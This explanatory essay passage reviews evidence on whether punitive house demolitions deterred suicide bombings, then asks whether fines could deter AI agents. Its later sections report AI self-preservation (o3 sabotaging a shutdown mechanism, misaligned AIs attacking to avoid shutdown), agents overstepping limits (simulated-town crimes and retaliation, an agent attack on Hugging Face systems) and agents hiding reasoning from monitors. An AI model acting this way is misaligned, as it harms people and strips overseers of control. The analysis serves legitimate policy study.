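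The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. The 48.7 per cent comes from an analysis that leaves out Rafah, on the Egyptian border. With Rafah included, the estimate falls by about two-thirds and is no longer statistically significant. The researchers had a reason to treat Rafah as an outlier, since about half of the precautionary demolitions took place there, but it produced only one suicide attacker in the whole uprising. Leaving it out therefore removes the clearest example of many demolitions with hardly any attacks. The result also isn't significant in the town-level data, and there were at most 28 attackers in the period it covers.

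### Fallah's re-analysis

The economist Belal Fallah challenged the main finding in *No, Punitive House Demolition Does Not Reduce Suicide Bombing* (2024). He used the same data and added monthly arrests in each district. The details below come from the 2023 working-paper version.

Fallah mainly objects to the year effect. Demolitions and attacks both changed from month to month, often because of events that affected every district. In spring 2002 the army sent 30,000 troops into Palestinian cities, and suicide attacks fell from 14 in March to 3 in July. Demolitions rose from 7 in June to 54 in December. A model with a year effect compares each month with the average for 2002. The later months had many demolitions and few attackers, so the fall can appear to be an effect of the demolitions even if the troops caused it.

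Fallah replaced the year effect with a separate effect for each month, so the model compares districts within the same month. A fall in attacks that happens everywhere at once therefore no longer counts as evidence that demolitions work. The table gives the main estimates as percentages, with approximate 95 per cent ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

| Model | Change in attackers for each extra demolition | Range |
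|---|---|---|
| Benmelech and colleagues, year effects and district trends | −5.3% | −8.7% to −1.7% |
| Fallah, month effects and district trends | −1.9% | −8.6% to +5.3% |
| Benmelech and colleagues, from May 2002, with curfews | −4.6% | −8.8% to −0.1% |
| Fallah, from May 2002, with month effects, curfews and arrests | −4.6% | −13.8% to +5.6% |

Fallah says the corrected effect is zero. His text gives the new coefficient as about 0.002, but his table shows −0.019, which is the 1.9 per cent in the second row. In the last row the estimate has become much less precise but hasn't shrunk. When he measured curfews in the previous month instead of the same month, the estimate was −2.5 per cent, again with a wide range.

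The original result had other weaknesses. Benmelech and colleagues reported that it held for individual towns as well as districts, but Fallah found that their town-level analysis still used the number of demolitions in the whole district. When demolitions were counted by town, the effect was not significant. Measuring curfews a month earlier also made the district result insignificant, even with the original year effects.

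### Arrests or demolitions?

Fallah thinks arrests reduced the attacks. The army arrested about 180 Palestinians a month before the spring 2002 operation and 485 a month afterwards, mostly in the districts where it also demolished the most houses. From May 2002, each extra arrest in a district was associated with roughly 2 per cent fewer attackers the next month.

Incapacitation is a plausible but unproven explanation, since a bomb-maker in prison can't make bombs. Over the whole uprising, the effect of arrests was close to zero. Fallah looked only at the later period because large-scale arrests began then, but he gave that reason with the benefit of hindsight. The raids that produced the arrests also killed militants and destroyed bomb workshops. Israel was also putting up checkpoints and a separation barrier, and he had no monthly figures for either. He objected to the demolition result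 because something else was happening in the same places at the same time, and that objection also applies to his own result on arrests.

He also argues that suicide attackers do not weigh consequences as deterrence requires, citing a study of 101 attacks in which revenge was the main motive of 71 of the bombers. But someone can want revenge and still hesitate to make their parents homeless. Israeli officials also describe relatives who contacted the army to stop an attack and save their house. If those accounts are true, the threat of demolition sometimes led relatives to intervene even when it did not deter the bomber, though nobody has counted how often.

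### What is left of the finding

The claim that punitive demolitions reduce suicide attacks has lost most of its support. It depended on a model in which the effects of demolitions and a military campaign were easy to confuse. With a better model, the evidence is consistent with a modest reduction in attacks, no effect or a modest increase. Fallah has not shown that the effect is zero, because with only 150 attackers spread over 1,008 observations, the data may be too sparse to settle the question.

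Both papers compare districts within a month, so they could also miss an effect that was the same everywhere, such as news of the policy frightening or angering potential attackers equally in every district. The same problem with year effects could affect the finding that precautionary demolitions backfired, which Fallah did not re-test.

### The army's advice and the court's decision

An Israeli military committee concluded in 2005 that house demolitions did not deter potential suicide bombers. The army chief, Moshe Ya'alon, had set it up to review the policy. The defence minister, Shaul Mofaz, halted demolitions in February of that year. The number of suicide attackers was slightly lower in 2005 than in 2004, but the uprising was ending, so the number might not have surged even if demolitions had been deterring some attackers.

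Israel resumed demolishing houses in mid-2014. That November, human rights groups asked the Supreme Court to stop the policy, and three judges unanimously refused. According to Fallah, the judges relied on the army's assessment and on an early version of the paper by Benmelech and colleagues. Judges in this and other cases urged the authorities to check periodically whether demolitions worked and to supply data, but the court has continued to accept the army's assessment.

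Even if the study had been right, it was a poor basis for that decision. It covered suicide attacks, which had stopped when the uprising ended, and the benefit it found lasted about a month. Benmelech and colleagues warned that demolitions might increase other kinds of attack, on which they had no suitable data. They also thought that terror campaigns begin and end mainly for political reasons. By the time of Fallah's working paper, the army had demolished or sealed 116 more houses.

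### The people in the house

The main objection to punitive demolitions is that they punish people who did nothing. During the uprising, 47 per cent of the suspects whose houses the army demolished were already dead and 32 per cent were in prison, so it was their families who lost their homes. The Fourth Geneva Convention forbids punishing people for offences they did not personally commit, and bars an occupying power from destroying property unless military operations make it absolutely necessary.

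Israel relies on that exception, and its Supreme Court has accepted deterrence as a military necessity. In an earlier case, a judge acknowledged that a mother and her children would lose their home, but said of the demolition: "It is not a punitive measure. It aims, rather, to deter." The International Committee of the Red Cross reads "military operations" more narrowly, as the movements and actions of armed forces in combat. Critics add that Israel has never demolished the home of a Jewish citizen for a comparable attack. The court has replied that such attacks are not common enough to require deterrence.

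It makes little difference to the family whether a demolition is meant to punish or to deter. A demolition can deter only by hurting people the attacker loves, so their suffering is how the policy is meant to work. Some people would reject such a policy however many attacks it prevented. Anyone who accepts it in principle still needs good evidence that it prevents attacks, and the only statistical evidence the court had in 2014 has not held up well.

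## What does the human evidence suggest about AI agents whose goals are not money?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, such as booking travel or managing warehouse stock. If an agent causes harm, the victim can try to sue the person or company that owns it. Some legal scholars also want the law to act on the agent itself, because owners can't predict or watch everything it does. The agent would hold its own money and lose it if it broke the law. It might also have to put up a sum in advance, as a defendant does with bail.

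Fines and forfeiture can change what an AI agent does only if losing money makes a difference to it. An agent's goal is usually something other than money, such as finishing a user's task. In this respect it is a little like an ideological offender, although it need not believe in a cause.

### Does an AI agent have a reason to avoid losing money?

Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how fines or imprisonment could deter them. Developers might be able to build in such motives, but he warns against it. An agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else, and one that cared about its freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down.

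Kolt adds that AI agents often cause harm through incompetence. For example, a customer service agent might get a company's policy wrong because a question is unlike anything in its training, not because it weighed a gain against a penalty. Liability could still help, as it does in Shavell's model of accidents, by giving the agent a reason to check its answers or pass hard questions to a person, but only if the agent knows it might be wrong.

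Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, think that penalties can work on any competent agent that pursues a goal, because it needs money, energy and above all computing power to reach that goal. The agent only has to recognise that it will fail without resources, even if it doesn't want money for its own sake or fear losing it. Agents already adapt to resource limits, for example by moving work to the cloud when the local hardware is slow.

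One proposal is a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation", which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. If its agents broke the law, a court would take some of the resources they needed for their goals.

Kolt and Arbel and colleagues disagree less than they seem to, because Kolt mainly discusses money as an end and Arbel and colleagues discuss it as a means. Activists who would never sell their cause can still respond to fines, because they need money to pursue it. So the effect of a fine on an AI agent depends on whether the agent's goal requires money that a court can reach. An agent that books one flight with its user's card and then stops running has no further use for money, and the fine would fall on the user. An agent that runs a warehouse for years from its own account has much more to lose. Kolt's warning still applies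 to the warehouse agent, which would have a reason to guard its account against its owner as well as the courts.

### What if the agent expects to be shut down anyway?

Salib and Goldstein, who also co-wrote the proposal for algorithmic corporations, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that under current law, threats of punishment would not deter a capable misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those humans want it to have. The company that owns such an AI will want to shut it down or retrain it, because a replacement with better goals would be worth more.

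They model this as a game between humans and AIs. Each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is therefore the better choice for each side whatever the other does. Since the AI already expects humans to try to shut it down, threatening it with a fine or criminal penalty can't make its prospects worse.

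This conclusion depends on how certain the shutdown is. Let q be the chance that humans will shut the AI down however it behaves, and suppose that it gets the benefit of an offence first. A fine then matters only if the AI would otherwise have survived, so Becker's rule becomes

b > p(1 − q)F

If an offence is worth 5,000 to an AI that expects to survive, and the chance of a fine is one half, the fine has to exceed 10,000 to deter it. If the AI has a 90 per cent chance of being shut down, the fine has to exceed 100,000, and if shutdown is certain, no fine is enough. The same problem arises with human attackers who expect to die.

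Salib and Goldstein's solution is to give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. They wrote in an earlier article, *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (2024), that AIs without rights "have nothing to lose". If an AI had these rights, a court could take a little of its property for a small offence and more for a serious one, or ban it from certain kinds of business, as a crooked lawyer might be banned from practising.

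An AI could use its property to become more powerful, so Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight. They would base the penalty on how far a breach helped the AI to escape control, because the breach might not have harmed anyone yet. This follows Cooter's principle that a sanction should exceed the offender's gain. But they accept that rights would give an AI no reason to cooperate if it could defeat humans with almost no loss to itself and had nothing to gain from trade.

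The argument also depends on an AI treating shutdown as a loss. Arbel and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when the researchers told it to let "the machine", rather than "yourself", be shut down. Some models act to avoid shutdown, but because this tendency depends so much on wording, it is weak evidence that they consistently expect humans to destroy them.

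### Penalties in a simulated town

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested penalties on AI agents in a simulated town. Each run had ten agents that used the same Grok language model but had different written profiles. The agents had 39 tools for actions such as talking, voting and working, including four crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and arson. Every agent took one turn per game hour.

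An agent that punched or intimidated someone gained 80 points of Influence, a score that set its pay for work. Victims and witnesses could report crimes, and the offender lost 210 points if a report of intimidation was proven. In one version, a report of intimidation that matched a real crime had a 49 per cent chance of being proven, based on how often police in New South Wales take legal action. In the other, a signed record of every action proved all such reports. The agents' instructions specified which system applied.

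Each version ran five times, and each run lasted two game days. The median time between a sanction and the offender's next crime was one game hour, so the agent typically offended again on its next turn. The sanctioned agent committed another crime after 49 of the 57 sanctions, and seven of the other eight sanctions came in the last two hours of a run. One agent, called Anchor, received 54 of the sanctions and committed 233 of the 272 crimes.

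Anchor's profile contained instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", including through "physical confrontations". The other nine agents used the same model under the same rules and rarely offended, so the profile explains most of why Anchor committed so many crimes. The sanctions failed partly because crime gained offenders more points than it lost them. Agents reported only about a third of crimes, so Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that an offender lost an average of about 69 points per intimidation if proof was certain and 34 if it was not, compared with a gain of 80. By Becker's rule, an agent whose only goal was Influence should also have kept offending. Even with certain proof, the penalty would have had to exceed about 240 points to make intimidation a net loss on average.

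Influence was probably not Anchor's main motive, though. In an earlier study of the same town, the researchers switched off the effects of Influence in some runs. Crime fell in three of the six comparisons and rose in the other three. The researchers suggest that deterrence may depend more on what an agent's instructions tell it to want than on what happens to it afterwards. This is plausible for Anchor, but the other nine agents received only three sanctions in all, too few to show how an agent with a more ordinary profile would react.

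Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite two experiments whose results differ from their own. In *Law in Silico*, simulated crime fell when agents believed that punishments were more severe. In a donation game, costly punishment helped agents using one model to keep cooperating. Their own result is therefore weak evidence that AI agents in general ignore penalties.

### Trading the goal against money

Some people will not give up a sacred value for any amount of money, but it is unknown whether an AI agent would treat its goal the same way. The simulated town could not show this, because Anchor could create conflict and still expect a net gain in Influence.

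The effect of penalties on offending for a cause would be easier to test on an AI agent than on a person. Researchers could start the same agent from the same point hundreds of times, with a penalty of 0, 500 or 5,000 points, and it would have no memory of the earlier runs. If offending fell as the penalty rose, the agent would be weighing its goal against the points it could lose. If offending never fell, the agent might rank the goal above any number of points, or might simply be ignoring the penalty. Researchers could distinguish these by checking whether it protected its points when doing so did not conflict with its goal.

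### Running out of means

AI agents most resemble human offenders in the budget effect, where losing money leaves less to spend on the cause. Limodio found that armed groups in Pakistan carried out more attacks when they received more money. An AI agent may depend on resources even more heavily, because it can't do anything without computing power, while people can hold a sit-in with almost no money.

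This helps a court only if the agent pays for its own computing from property the court can seize. Under current law AIs own nothing, so a fine falls on the owner, who may keep paying to run the agent. Salib and Goldstein also point out that a capable AI could persuade people to help it or copy itself to other computers.

An agent might also make itself judgment-proof by running many algorithmic corporations and keeping little money in each. Arbel and colleagues think the cost of registering and funding each corporation would discourage this. They would also let courts pursue the human owners of corporations that held too little money.

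In the simulated town, penalties took Influence but left the agents able to offend again. Another version blocked the four crime tools completely. No crimes occurred in its five runs, but Anchor made 36 of the 37 blocked attempts. Blocking incapacitates agents without taking any money, so this result provides little evidence about fines. In a version that allowed a limited number of each crime, the agents in one run used up their allowance of intimidation and moved on to punching, much as protesters may change tactics when the penalties for one become too heavy. The researchers designed the blocking system themselves, but they fixed their plans for each study before its main runs and reported every run.

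### When someone else pays

Supporters can pay an activist's fine, and AI agents could similarly take on each other's punishments. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this problem with twins, Anna and Betty, who are both content as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna can confess to Betty's offences and take the punishment while Betty carries on. She can also give Betty all her property, leaving nothing for a court to take if it fines Anna. Punishing one twin achieves little unless the law treats them as a single offender.

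Copies of an AI agent could behave like these twins if they share a goal. They could act together more easily than human donors, since an agent can copy itself in moments, while a movement has to persuade each supporter to give. But the copies may not share a goal. An agent told to help a user might count only its own help to the user, and would then have no reason to sacrifice its resources for a copy.

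The comparison therefore holds for agents that share goals and can move money among themselves, but we don't know how common such agents will be. The algorithmic corporation is meant to deal with them by keeping their money in one place, where a court can take it no matter which agent broke the law. It would not stop a human owner from adding money to the account after a fine. A court could respond with a larger fine, but that would deter the owner rather than the agent.

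### Gaining from the penalty

Some civil disobedients want to be penalised, and Anchor may have been similar. In its reasoning, it treated being reported as more conflict, which was the goal in its profile, and not as a drawback. In terms of Becker's extended formula, it seems to have attached a positive value (v) to being penalised. Agents also committed 32 crimes in retaliation against others who had reported them.

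The reasons for welcoming the penalty differ, however. On Lai's theory, accepting punishment proves commitment because people who care less would not accept it. Accepting a fine does not prove an AI agent's commitment if the agent loses nothing it values. The agent might still gain from the fine if its goal were to attract attention or provoke a reaction, as Anchor's was. A court would therefore need to know what an agent had been told to do before fining it.

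### Fear

A person may obey the law out of fear even when breaking it would benefit them. There is no evidence here that AI agents feel fear, so this part of the comparison fails, or at least lacks support. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) hypothesize in *Deviant Machines* that theories of crime based on opportunities and controls may apply to AI agents more readily than theories that rely on human emotions.

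Arbel and colleagues' argument doesn't require agents to feel fear, because an agent can avoid a penalty by calculating its effect. But small or unlikely penalties could be less effective with such agents than with people, because an agent that only calculates has no reason to stop when the expected penalty is slightly smaller than the gain. It might also lack the anger that seems to make some activists more willing to break the law after a penalty. It is therefore unclear whether agents without fear or anger would be easier to deter than people.

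Penalties can encourage concealment even when fear plays no part. Lemieux and Abouzeid mention experiments in which penalising an AI's visible reasoning made its reasoning harder to monitor. Those penalties changed the model itself during training, so they are not much like a court fine. But the experiments do suggest that penalising only visible misconduct can lead an agent to hide it, as when activists move from open protest to secret sabotage.

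### A committed core and a deterrable fringe

A heavier penalty may drive away a movement's occasional supporters while its committed members continue. The earlier study of the simulated town found a similar pattern. Each version ran five times, for three game days, and agents could report crimes only at a police station.

| Version | Anchor's crimes | Crimes by the other nine agents | Proven reports |
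|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 152 | 39 | 0 |
| Proof depended on witnesses | 249 | 18 | 17 |
| Signed record proved every matching report | 251 | 9 | 11 |

The other nine agents committed fewer crimes when the town enforced its rules, while Anchor committed more. When agents could report from anywhere, the nine again committed fewer crimes with certain proof than without it (11 versus 28). Few of the nine were sanctioned, so the difference probably came from reading about enforcement in their instructions, or from chance. Anchor's increase could easily be chance too, since total crimes with a signed record ranged from 2 to 123 per run.

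The evidence for the split is therefore suggestive in this town, and it is unknown whether the split would appear elsewhere. The researchers also took Anchor's profile from an existing simulation that had given one agent a taste for conflict, so they did not discover a committed core among agents that started out alike.

Agents that start out alike may not divide into a small core and a large fringe. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe an incident in July 2026 in which agents running on an internal OpenAI model broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. No one had threatened them with fines, so the incident can't show how many a penalty would have deterred. But if most copies of an agent respond to a penalty in the same way, a slight increase in a fine could take it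 from deterring almost none of them to deterring almost all.

Developers can also change a committed agent in ways that no court can change an activist, by rewriting its profile, retraining it or removing a tool. If Anchor's instructions caused most of the crime in the town, changing them would probably have reduced it more than raising the penalty. That option isn't available if the developer wants the agent to behave that way or has lost control of it. A penalty on the agent would then have to work by taking resources it needs.
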